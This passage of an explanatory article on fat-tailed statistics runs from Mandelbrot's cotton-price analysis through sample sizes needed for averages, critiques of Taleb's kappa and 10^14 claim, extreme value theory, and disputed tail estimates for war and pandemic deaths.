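Dependence between the draws can break the principle. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies how much dependence is possible before the principle fails, and notes that it clearly fails in the extreme case. If all n losses are equal because they share one cause, the total exceeds x when each loss exceeds x/n. Under a power law, such a total is n^α times as likely as a single loss exceeding x, compared with n times for independent losses. For 100 losses with α = 1.5, the shared cause makes an extreme total ten times as likely as it would be with independent losses.

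### Mandelbrot's cotton prices

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled price changes as independent normal draws. By the time economists took up his model around 1960, they knew that large changes happened more often than it predicted. Early in 1961 Mandelbrot visited Harvard to lecture on the distribution of incomes, and saw a diagram on the economist Hendrik Houthakker's blackboard that was almost identical to the one he was about to draw. The diagram was of cotton prices, which Houthakker had given up trying to model.

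Mandelbrot used three series: daily closing prices in New York from 1900 to 1905, a daily index for the United States from 1944 to 1958, and New York closing prices on the 15th of each month from 1880 to 1940. For each, he calculated changes in the logarithm of the price and plotted how often they exceeded each size, with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot, a power-law tail is a straight line with slope -α. The curves for rises and falls in all three series had nearly the same shape as the curve for a stable distribution with α = 1.7, and differed mainly in scale.

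The agreement between daily and monthly changes mattered more than the slope. If the changes had been independent with a finite variance, monthly changes would have looked closer to normal than daily ones, whereas sums of independent changes from a stable distribution keep the same shape.

A common alternative was to trace the largest changes to particular causes, remove them, and model the rest as normally distributed. Mandelbrot objected that there was no gap in the data between the outliers and the other changes, so the choice of what to remove was arbitrary. The rest would look normal only because the largest changes had been removed.

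*The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963) contained an error. An annotated reprint includes the correction Mandelbrot published in 1972. A footnote had been trimmed from the data sheets for 1900 to 1905, and he had read weekly average prices as Sunday closing prices. He reported that the corrected data fitted the theory better. For instance, a month had seemed to contain fewer trading days in the original analysis than it did, and the correction removed this discrepancy.

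Mandelbrot judged the fit by eye, and he acknowledged in the 1963 paper that large changes tend to follow large changes, so the draws were not independent. Mandelbrot (2001) claimed success for the model only with cotton, some other commodities, some securities and some interest rates.

### Later evidence on financial returns

Much larger data sets pointed to thinner tails. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues analysed about 40 million five-minute changes in the market value of the 1,000 largest American companies in 1994 and 1995. They divided each company's changes by its standard deviation and fitted a power law between 2 and 100 standard deviations. The exponent was 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls. An exponent near 3 means that the variance is finite and no stable distribution fits the tail.

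Weron objected in *Levy-stable distributions revisited* that common methods of estimating α give values that are too high when the true value is just below 2. A measured exponent of 3 could therefore come from a stable distribution with α of about 1.8. Gopikrishnan and colleagues had checked their method on artificial data from a power law with α = 3 and from an exponential distribution, but not from a stable distribution, so their check doesn't rule this out. The range of their data is better evidence against it, because the slope under a stable distribution with α = 1.8 would flatten towards 1.8 well before 100 standard deviations, and they found a slope near 3 throughout.

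Returns over longer periods provide a separate test, because sums of stable draws never become normal. *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations of individual companies* reports exponents near 3 for returns over periods from five minutes to 16 days. Beyond 16 days, the distribution of gains appeared to move slowly towards a normal shape, as it should if the variance is finite, but the distribution of losses did not appear to.

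Part of the disagreement comes from fitting different parts of the distribution. Biham, Huang and colleagues report in *Long-Time Fluctuations in a Dynamical Model of Stock Market Indices* that earlier work found a stable distribution with α = 1.4 in the central peak of returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but an exponent of about 3 in the tails. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* reports that the stable distribution fits only out to perhaps four standard deviations. It also cites work suggesting that the tails in some markets fall off faster than any power law, and so would have no tail exponent.

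The exponent α isn't always 3, either. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) describes estimates from different markets as consistently around 3, but *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) concludes that the pattern isn't universal enough to be a law, and cites exponents between 2.5 and 4 for individual stocks. *Nonuniversal distributions of stock returns in an emerging market* (2010) found no common exponent among Chinese shares. For the central limit theorem, it matters only whether α is above 2, and most of the evidence on stock returns over short periods suggests that it is.

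A finite variance can still be hard to measure. If returns have a tail exponent of α = 3, their squares have an exponent of 1.5. The sample variance is essentially an average of those squares, so even with independent returns its error follows the infinite-variance rule and shrinks only as n^(-1/3). With 100 times as much data, the estimated variance is only about 4.6 times as precise, and any error bar based on it is uncertain too.

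## How much data an average needs

Limit theorems describe how sums and averages behave as the number of draws grows without limit, but a forecaster with 50 or 5,000 observations needs to know their preasymptotic behaviour, which is how they behave before a limit theorem becomes accurate. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, complains that he found nothing in the 9,400 pages of the *Encyclopedia of Statistical Science* on how long convergence takes. The Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, does address this by bounding the error of the normal approximation at every sample size, but it requires a finite third moment, so it doesn't cover power laws with α of 3 or below.

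### The rate of convergence

For α between 1 and 2, the error of an average shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α - 1), as noted in the previous section. Splitting the draws into large and ordinary ones explains this rate. Take n draws from a Pareto distribution with minimum L, and let c = n^(1/α)L, the typical size of the largest draw. On average one draw exceeds c, and such a draw usually shifts the sum by an amount on the order of c.

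The other draws lie between L and c, so their variance is finite. The contribution to the mean square from values below c is

α/(2-α) · L²[(c/L)^(2-α) - 1],

which for large n is proportional to L²n^(2/α - 1). Adding n such draws multiplies this by n, so the variance of their sum is proportional to L²n^(2/α) and its standard deviation to n^(1/α)L. The large draws and the ordinary ones therefore contribute errors of the same order. Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which is proportional to

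n^(1/α)/n = n^(-(1-1/α)).

To reduce the error by a factor of k, a forecaster needs k^(α/(α-1)) times as much data, instead of k² times. Averaging 30 normal draws reduces the error of a single draw by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. The last column of the table gives the number of draws needed for the same reduction.

| Tail exponent | Error shrinks as | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it tenfold | Draws equivalent to 30 normal ones |
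|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | n^(-0.5) | 4 times | 100 times | 30 |
| 1.75 | n^(-0.43) | 5 times | 215 times | 53 |
| 1.5 | n^(-0.33) | 8 times | 1,000 times | 160 |
| 1.25 | n^(-0.2) | 32 times | 100,000 times | 4,900 |
| 1.16 | n^(-0.14) | 150 times | 18 million times | 230,000 |
| 1.13 | n^(-0.12) | 410 times | 490 million times | 2.6 million |

### The 80/20 distribution

Under a Pareto distribution, the richest fifth hold 80% of the total when α is about 1.16. The mean is then about 7.2L and the median 1.8L. The probability that a draw exceeds the mean is about 7.2^(-1.16), or one in ten.

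A typical sample average is also too low. Half of all samples of 1,000 draws contain nothing above about 530L, although values above that account for 37% of the mean. The averages of these samples centre on 4.6L. With a million draws, half of the samples contain nothing above about 200,000L, and their averages centre on only 6.2L. In large samples, the average is below the true mean about 86% of the time.

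The sample mean's average absolute error is about half the true mean with 1,000 draws and a fifth of it with a million. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true mean takes well over 100 million draws. For an exponential distribution, 64 draws are enough to do the same.

### Taleb's kappa

The tail exponent determines the rate in the limit, but two distributions with the same α can behave quite differently over the first hundred draws. Taleb's kappa (κ) measures the rate over a chosen range of sample sizes. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n independent draws, that is, the average distance of the sum from its expected value. Taleb uses this measure instead of the standard deviation because it is finite whenever the mean is. For two sample sizes n₀ and n, kappa is the number that satisfies

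M(n)/M(n₀) = (n/n₀)^(1/(2-κ)),

or equivalently

κ(n₀, n) = 2 - ln(n/n₀) / ln[M(n)/M(n₀)].

When κ is 0, the deviation of the sum grows as √n and the average improves at the normal rate. When κ is near 1, the deviation grows almost as fast as n, so more data barely improves the average. For a stable distribution with α between 1 and 2, κ is 2-α at every sample size, but for other distributions it changes with n. The table gives Taleb's values for Pareto distributions and the limits they approach.

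| Pareto tail exponent | From 1 to 2 draws | From 1 to 30 | From 1 to 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Taleb considers the normal approximation very unreliable when κ is above 0.15. He estimates κ at about 0.2 for the S&P 500 and between 0.3 and 0.7 for single stocks.

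He also uses κ to convert a normal sample of size n_g into an equivalent sample from another distribution, and here his formula is wrong. By the definition of κ, the error of an average falls as n^(-(1-κ)/(2-κ)). Setting this equal to the normal error, n_g^(-1/2), gives

n = n_g^((2-κ)/(2(1-κ))),

but Taleb has n_g^(1/(1-κ)), which is larger whenever κ is between 0 and 1. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a symmetric distribution with α = 3, he concludes that 120 draws match 30 normal ones. His own exact expression for M(n) gives 44. For the Pareto distribution with α = 3 he gives 543, whereas his values of κ imply about 60. The same formula leads him to say that an 80/20 distribution, for which he takes α = 1.14, needs over 10⁹ more observations than a normal one. The corrected formula, with κ = 2-α, gives a total of about a million.

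### The claim of 10¹⁴ observations

In a post about forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb (2020) gives an even larger figure. He writes that the average of an 80/20 quantity, with α near 1.13, needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as significant as the average of 30 normal ones. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) repeats the number as the sample needed to match the "gains in reliability" from 30 normal draws, and cites Taleb's book. By the simple rate, the number should be 30^(α/(2(α-1))), or 2.6 million.

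The book has a table of equivalent sample sizes for stable distributions. For α = 9/8 and a tail on one side only, it lists 1.86 × 10¹⁴. Taleb's expression for the mean absolute deviation of a stable distribution reproduces this number if

n = (√30 · R)^(α/(α-1)),

where R is the mean absolute deviation of one stable draw divided by that of one normal draw with the same width parameter. For α = 9/8, R is 7.03 and the exponent is 9, so n = (5.48 × 7.03)⁹ = 1.86 × 10¹⁴. Without R, the result is 5.48⁹, or 4.4 million. The remaining factor of 42 million is 7.03⁹, the extra data needed because a single stable draw starts with an error seven times as large.

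The published figure therefore holds only for a narrow claim, that a one-sided stable distribution with α = 9/8 needs about 10¹⁴ draws to reach the same absolute error as 30 draws from a normal distribution with the same width parameter. Matching the width parameters is arbitrary, because the parameter measures different things for different values of α. "Gains in reliability" describes a different comparison, in which both distributions start with the same error. Taleb's own definition of equivalent samples, in the 2018 paper, requires equal mean absolute deviations. On that basis, a Pareto distribution with α = 1.13 needs about 4 million draws, slightly more than the simple rate suggests, because its sums approach the stable shape gradually.

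Any such number is also very sensitive to α. With α = 9/8, the richest fifth own 84% of the total. Using α = 1.16, which gives 80%, reduces the published figure to about 40 billion and the figure from the simple rate to 230,000. Taleb's book is also inconsistent. The text around the table gives 10¹¹, while a later chapter states that convergence can be 10¹³ times slower than for the normal distribution.

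Taleb and his co-authors' practical point still holds after the correction, because their study of pandemics uses 72 events and no archive will ever hold 4 million independent ones. But for an 80/20 quantity, a million draws estimate the average about as well as 40 draws from a normal distribution, so Taleb and his co-authors go too far when they say that a million observations of a fat-tailed variable can be as unscientific a basis for a claim as a single observation.

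### Slow convergence with a finite variance

An average can be imprecise at realistic sample sizes even when the variance is finite. If the logarithm of a log-normal quantity has a standard deviation of s = 2, the standard error of the quantity's average shrinks exactly as 1/√n from the first draw. But the mean is 7.4 times the median, and 84% of draws fall below the mean. Taleb and colleagues plot a nearly identical case, in which 85% of draws fall below the mean and half of all draws fall below 13% of it.

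Half of the log-normal's mean comes from the largest 2.3% of draws, and 16% comes from the largest one in 740. Its standard deviation is 7.3 times its mean, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean takes about 5,400 draws. For adult height, one person is enough. The usual error bar is also valid only if the average is roughly normally distributed, which takes much more than 170,000 draws by the rule in Bouchaud and Potters. Taleb's κ is higher when extra draws reduce the error of the average more slowly. His approximate formula gives κ = 0.89 for the log-normal when going from one draw to two, which is higher than for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.25. As the number of draws grows without limit, κ approaches 0 for the log-normal and 0.75 for the Pareto, but a few dozen observations are far too few for a forecaster to rely on those values.

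When α is just above 2, a Pareto distribution has a finite variance, but samples often underestimate it. With α = 2.1 the variance is 17.4L², but half of the mean square comes from values above 1,024L, which occur about once in two million draws. Half of all samples of 1,000 contain nothing above 32L. The variance within those samples is about 2.7L² on average, so error bars calculated from them are about 40% as wide as they should be.

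Taleb and colleagues recommend treating any variable with α of 2.5 or below as impossible to forecast in practice, and Cirillo repeats the advice in his part of the review *Forecasting* (2020). But for a pure Pareto distribution with α = 2.5, Taleb's κ implies that the average of 100 draws has a mean absolute error of only 6% of the true mean. The rule is therefore too strict for the average of a pure Pareto distribution, although the average may converge much more slowly for a quantity that follows a power law only in its far tail. The rule makes more sense as a warning about error bars and the probability of very large errors.

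### Alternatives to the plain average

Statisticians have developed estimators of the mean that are less sensitive to a few enormous draws. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) uses three of them to choose repeatedly among options with heavy-tailed rewards. The truncated mean replaces every draw above a threshold with zero before averaging, and the threshold rises with the sample size. The median-of-means divides the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Olivier Catoni's estimator finds the value at which deviations above and below it cancel out, with large deviations counted only in proportion to their logarithm.

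The median-of-means shows why such methods work. Suppose the variance σ² is finite and each block has m draws. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average has at most a one-in-four chance of missing the mean by more than 2σ/√m. The median of the block averages can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. With 40 blocks, the chance of this is below one in 1,700, and it falls exponentially as the number of blocks grows.

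When the variance is finite, other estimators can be much more reliable than the plain average. For a failure probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the plain average is within 1,000 standard errors of the mean. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) gives an estimator whose margin of error approaches σ√(2 ln(1/β)/n) for failure probability β. At one in a million, that is about 5.3 standard errors, close to the margin for normal data. Catoni's original method required a known variance or a bounded fourth moment, but according to *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (2023), Lee and Valiant later removed both requirements.

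When α is below 2, however, no estimator can improve on the slow rate in general. Suppose one quantity is always zero, and another equals n^(1/α) with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero. The mean of the second is n^(1/α)/n = n^(-(1-1/α)), and its moment of order α is 1 for every n. In about 37% of samples of size n, the second quantity is zero every time, so the sample is identical to one from the first. Any estimate made from a sample of zeros must miss at least one of the two means by at least half the distance between them, and that distance shrinks only at the slow rate.

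*Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) proves a general version of this limit and corrects a small mistake in the constants of an earlier proof by Devroye and colleagues. *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (Cherapanamjeri, Tripuraneni and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to several dimensions and gives an estimator that attains it.

Robust estimators can still reduce the risk of a very large error when the variance is infinite. By the single-big-jump formula, the error that a plain average exceeds with a small probability δ is proportional to δ^(-1/α). *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) proves that deviations of this order occur for some distributions. For the best estimators, the error grows only as [ln(1/δ)]^(1-1/α). With α = 1.5 and δ = 0.001, the factor is 100 for the plain average and 1.9 for the best estimators,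 ignoring constants.

Taleb objects that "robust statistics is not robust", because a measure that hardly responds to an extreme event may leave out the most informative observation. The objection is strongest for positive quantities with a small α. If a forecaster truncates 1,000 draws from the 80/20 distribution at n^(1/α)L, or about 385L, the expected estimate is 38% too low. The median-of-means is also biased downwards, because most block averages are below the mean. These biases shrink as the sample grows, so the objection doesn't refute the theorems. But at realistic sample sizes, a forecaster who uses these methods to estimate the mean may get a result that is consistently too low.

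The lower bound applies to methods that must work for every distribution with a given finite moment. If the distribution is known to be exactly Pareto, estimating α and substituting it into the formula for the mean, αL/(α-1), is far more accurate than taking the plain average. With 1,000 draws from the 80/20 distribution and a known minimum L, the standard error of α is about 0.037, and an error of that size changes the estimated mean by roughly 20%. The average absolute error in the mean is about 16%, compared with about 50% for the plain average. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the same power law continues beyond the largest observation.

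## Estimating a tail from few observations

When an average is unreliable, a forecaster can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values of a sample. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) gives the example of Dutch engineers, who used it to decide how high to build sea dykes. A dyke has to withstand the highest water levels, and the average level is almost useless for estimating them.

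### The largest value

The largest of n independent draws is at most x only if every draw is, which has probability [1 - P(X > x)]ⁿ. For Pareto draws with minimum L, take x = n^(1/α)L·y, which is y times the typical size of the largest draw. A single draw exceeds this level with probability y^(-α)/n, so

P(largest draw ≤ n^(1/α)L·y) = (1 - y^(-α)/n)ⁿ → exp(-y^(-α)).

This limit is the Fréchet distribution, and its tail is as fat as that of a single draw. Other kinds of tail lead to two other limits, the Gumbel and the Weibull. Work by Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928 and by Gnedenko in 1943 showed that if the largest draw, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution, it is one of these three. Unlike the central limit theorem, this result doesn't require a finite variance or even a finite mean. It also doesn't guarantee that a limit exists, and the largest prize from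 repeated St Petersburg games has none.

| Limit | Tail of a single draw | Examples | With 1,000 times as many draws, the largest value typically … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | Power law | Pareto, Cauchy | becomes 100 times as large (Pareto, α = 1.5) |
| Gumbel | Falls faster than any power law | Normal, exponential, log-normal | rises by 6.9 times the mean (exponential) |
| Weibull | Ends at a finite upper limit | Uniform | comes 1,000 times closer to the limit (uniform) |

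The formula exp[-(1 + ξx)^(-1/ξ)] covers all three limits. The shape parameter ξ is positive for the Fréchet, zero for the Gumbel and negative for the Weibull. For a power law, ξ = 1/α.

### Values above a threshold

A forecaster who keeps only the largest value discards most of the information about the tail. The second main result, from the 1970s, uses every draw above a high threshold u. For nearly all common distributions, the amount by which such draws exceed u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

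P(X - u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(-1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. For a Pareto quantity the formula is exact. The left side is then [(u + y)/u]^(-α) = (1 + y/u)^(-α), so ξ = 1/α and β = u/α. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(-y/β), and when ξ is negative, the tail ends at u + β/|ξ|.

The forecaster has to choose the threshold. Setting it too low biases the estimate, because the fit then includes ordinary values that don't follow the tail's formula, and setting it too high makes the estimate imprecise because few values remain. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026), a review of the theory's uses in machine learning, treats the number of values above the threshold, k, as the effective sample size. By this measure, a sample of 1,000 observations with 25 above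 the threshold has an effective size of 25.

### The Hill estimator

If a quantity follows a power law above u, the logarithm ln(X/u) exceeds t when X exceeds u·e^t, which has probability e^(-αt). The logarithms therefore have an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, even if X itself has no mean. Their variance is finite, so the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem both apply to them. The Hill estimator is the reciprocal of their average:

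α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)],

where x₁, …, x_k are the k values above the threshold. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the average of k logarithms has a relative error of 1/√k. The estimate of α has about the same relative error, which gives a standard error of roughly α/√k.

Taleb calls it a paradox that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a fat one. The same relation between a quantity and its logarithm explains this. Deaths depend exponentially on the growth rate, so a modest error in the rate can become an enormous error in the death toll.

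Suppose that 25 of 1,000 insurance claims exceed $1 million and that the Hill estimate of the tail exponent from those 25 is 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√25 = 0.3, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. An exact calculation for a pure power law gives nearly the same interval, 0.97 to 2.14. Both intervals extend below 1 and above 2, so we can't tell from these data whether the mean or the variance is finite.

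The insurer's estimates of large claims depend heavily on α. The claim size exceeded once in 10,000 claims is 250^(1/α) million dollars, because claims above the threshold are 250 times as frequent, at 25 in 1,000. This size is $40 million for α = 1.5, $14 million for α = 2.1 and $460 million for α = 0.9. The mean of the claims above the threshold is $3 million, $1.9 million and infinite, respectively. More data would help, but slowly when α is near a boundary such as 1, where the mean becomes infinite. If the estimate were 1.1, ruling out an infinite mean would take about 465 claims above the threshold.

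### Power law or log-normal

The Hill estimator produces a value of α from any set of numbers above a threshold, whether or not they follow a power law. For a century the usual check was to look for a straight line on a plot like Mandelbrot's for cotton prices, with both axes logarithmic. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that the method is unreliable in two ways. (They quote the exponent of the density, which is higher by one than the α used here.)

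Fitting a line to a histogram can give a badly wrong estimate of α. For 10,000 draws from a power law with α = 1.5, a line fitted to a histogram with bins of equal width implied α = 0.39, with a reported error of only 0.05. A forecaster would have wrongly concluded that the mean was infinite. On the same data, the Hill estimate was 1.50, and lines fitted to the survival function gave about 1.48.

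A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law. When Clauset and colleagues plotted 100 draws each from the tails of a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, all three plots looked roughly straight.

They recommend a formal test instead. The researcher finds the threshold above which a power law fits the data most closely, and generates many artificial samples from the fitted law. The researcher rejects the power law if fewer than 10% of those samples lie further from their own best fits than the data do from theirs. Finally, the researcher compares how probable the data are under the power law and under rival distributions.

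Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that earlier work had conjectured to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the first test. The seven that failed include the net worth of the 400 richest Americans, although the power law fitted that data at least as well as most of the alternatives. The comparison with the log-normal was usually inconclusive, and they could rule out the log-normal only for the sizes of files sent over the web. They considered the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, though even there the comparison with the log-normal was far from significant.

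With 100 observations or fewer, the test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from a log-normal or an exponential distribution. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of a power law in the small samples common in disaster research. The choice between a power law and a log-normal still matters for forecasts beyond the largest observation, because the log-normal tail eventually falls much faster.

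### Tails with an upper limit

No war or disease can kill more people than are alive, so the mean number of deaths is finite whatever the estimate of α. Strictly speaking, a bounded quantity belongs to the Weibull class. But according to Cirillo and Taleb (2015), *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's population, and the tail can look exactly like an unbounded power law far below the limit.

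Their solution is to stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity. If Y is the number of deaths, L the threshold and H the world's population, they define

Z = L - H·ln[(H - Y)/(H - L)].

With a population of 7.7 billion and a low threshold, 100 million deaths become 100.7 million and a billion become 1.07 billion, so the observed data hardly change. Half the population becomes 5.3 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values of Z and convert the result back into deaths. Since the mean is the area under the survival function, this gives

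mean of Y = L + (1 - L/H) ∫₀^∞ (1 + ξz/β)^(-1/ξ) e^(-z/H) dz.

The factor e^(-z/H) comes from the conversion and makes the integral finite for every ξ. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, rescaled to the 2015 population, the sample average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. Across the thresholds they tried, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the sample average.

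The exact value of H has little effect on the shadow mean, which rises only to 40.4 million when H is raised from 7.2 to 9 billion. The formula for Z has more effect because it determines how quickly the tail falls near the limit, where there are no data. Another smooth transformation could fit the record equally well and give a different mean.

### Has war declined since 1945?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the world has become more peaceful over the past two thousand years. *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* notes that he also conceded we will never know which century was the worst. *Apparent decline of war* reports that annual battle deaths have fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s. If α is below 1, however, the death toll over a few decades depends mostly on whether they include one enormous war, so deaths can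 fall this much without any change in the underlying risk.

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths each. They estimated ξ = 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12, from the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. This puts α at about 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.80. Many of the death tolls are doubtful. The usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, 13 million, could be ten times too high. But the estimate of ξ hardly changed when Cirillo and Taleb varied the death tolls within the historians' ranges or left out some conflicts.

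They found no trend in the timing of large conflicts, which seemed to occur at random and at a constant average rate. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths were on average 93 years apart. At that rate, the probability of 60 years without one is e^(-60/93), or 52%. If death tolls are rescaled to today's population, the average gap is 35 years and the probability is 18%. Sixty years without such a conflict is not strong evidence in either case that the risk has fallen.

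*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines the question using wars between states, which have better records. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes the same work. Clauset used 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. For the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated α = 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07, as the formula α/√k predicts. He defined large wars as the top quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

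| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| of which 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated histories in which nothing changed by keeping the years in which wars began and drawing each war's size at random from the record. Of these histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. He estimated that the current pattern would have to last about another century to become statistically significant.

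The 62% is high partly because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the simulated history, whereas the historical claim is about the years after the Second World War. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, there is about a 10% chance that five or fewer would have begun in the last 64 years. That is weak evidence of a decline, and weaker still because people chose the period after noticing how quiet it was.

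Clauset also concludes that any change can't have been dramatic, but his counts don't support this. The rate of large wars after 1940 was 0.48 times the earlier rate, and a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.18 to 1.3. The data are therefore compatible with both no change and a fall of four fifths.

Other statistical work disputes the constant rate. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods designed for heavy-tailed data and found changes around 1910 and 1950, before and after the world wars, as well as in the 1830s and around 1994. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* reports that the intervals between interstate conflicts follow a power law, whereas a constant rate would produce exponentially distributed intervals. If wars come in clusters separated by long gaps, a long peace is less surprising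 than it would be under a constant rate.

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Pinker divides deaths by world population, which is appropriate for measuring the risk to an individual. Clauset objects that dividing by a growing population nearly always produces an apparent decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found that wars had not become more severe despite strong population growth, so a smaller share of humanity dies in a typical war. The risk per person may well have fallen, but the record is too short to determine whether another war on the scale of the Second World War has become less likely. Under Clauset's model, which assumes no change, the probability of such a war is 43% per century.

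### Deaths in pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll is 4.9 million and the median 76,000. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of the total. They estimated ξ = 1.62 from the 25 epidemics with about 200,000 deaths or more, so α is about 0.62 and the mean would be infinite if world population did not limit the death toll.

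The standard error of ξ is 0.52, much larger than in the war study, because there are so few large epidemics. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 2.64 for ξ and from 0.38 to 1.67 for α. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite, but they prefer to treat it as infinite because of the shape of several plots. The interval narrowly supports their claim that the variance is infinite.

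Cirillo and Taleb tested the result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20% and by leaving out up to seven epidemics, and ξ always stayed above 1. These tests address errors in the records but not the small number of epidemics. A change of 20% is small compared with the uncertainty in their table, which puts deaths from the 1918 influenza at between 17 and 100 million. They entered COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the toll in April 2020, which was too low for it to be included in the tail.

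*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that a log-normal fits all 72 epidemics well. A power law was an adequate alternative only for the 21 largest, which each killed more than about 350,000 people. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal, the plots looked like those that had persuaded Cirillo and Taleb.

He also found that the estimated α keeps rising with the threshold, as it should for a log-normal distribution. Hill estimates from Cirillo and Taleb's table rise too, from 0.38 for the 24 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths to 0.48 for the 14 with more than a million and 0.63 for the eight with more than 5 million. The standard errors are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.22, so the rise could be partly chance. The generalised Pareto fit gives a higher α than the Hill estimate from the same epidemics because its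 scale parameter allows for some of this curvature.

Corral stresses that the log-normal has a finite mean. For his fitted curve that mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill over 7.7 billion people. A forecaster therefore has to account for the size of the population whether they use the log-normal or the power law. Up to that limit, the two models give similar probabilities. Among epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, 4.7% would kill more than 100 million people under the power law and 4.2% under the log-normal. For more than a billion deaths, the figures are 1.1% and 0.7%.

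Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean for pandemics also contains a mistake. They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, where the sample average is 13.9 million, and 7 million for all 72 epidemics. But their formula gives 20.1 million only with a scale of 0.21 million, which describes epidemics of all sizes. The scale they fitted to the epidemics above the threshold, 1.17 million, gives a mean of 57 million for those epidemics and about 20 million for all 72, four times the overall sample average. Corral's log-normal gives an overall mean of about 14 million if no epidemic can kill more than 7.7 billion people.

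Even the corrected figure is unreliable as a forecast. About 70% of the 57 million comes from epidemics that would kill more than a billion people, seven times the toll of the worst on record. If ξ varies over its 95% interval while the scale stays fixed, the mean above the threshold ranges from 3 million to about 270 million. One distribution also may not describe 2,500 years in which medicine, travel and population all changed. The data do show that the sample average is probably too low and that its error is very large, but they don't establish that α is below 1.

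### Dragon kings

A power law that holds at every size implies that a catastrophe is a larger version of an ordinary event. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* draws this conclusion for wars, where one formula gives the frequency of both small and catastrophic ones. The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls "dragon kings", are much larger than the power law fitted to the other events would predict. He attributes them to an additional mechanism that is absent from ordinary events. One of his examples is Paris, which is far larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest.

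Sornette also argues that people can sometimes anticipate such events, because the mechanism takes time to build up. In his account of stock market bubbles, rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further, so prices grow faster than exponentially, with oscillations that become more rapid as the crash approaches. A forecaster who detected this pattern could estimate when the crash was likely, which nobody can do from the sizes of past crashes alone.

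One test for a dragon king compares the largest event with the second largest. Under a pure power law, the largest is at least r times the second largest with probability r^(-α), so a dragon king is harder to recognise from its size when the tail is fatter (α is smaller). With α = 3, the chance of a gap of at least tenfold is one in 1,000, so such a gap would be good evidence of a separate mechanism. With α = 0.62, the chance is 24%, and the same gap would be weak evidence. The Black Death killed 2.2 times as many people as the next-worst epidemic, the plague of Justinian, and the chance of a gap at least that large is 61% with α = 0.62.

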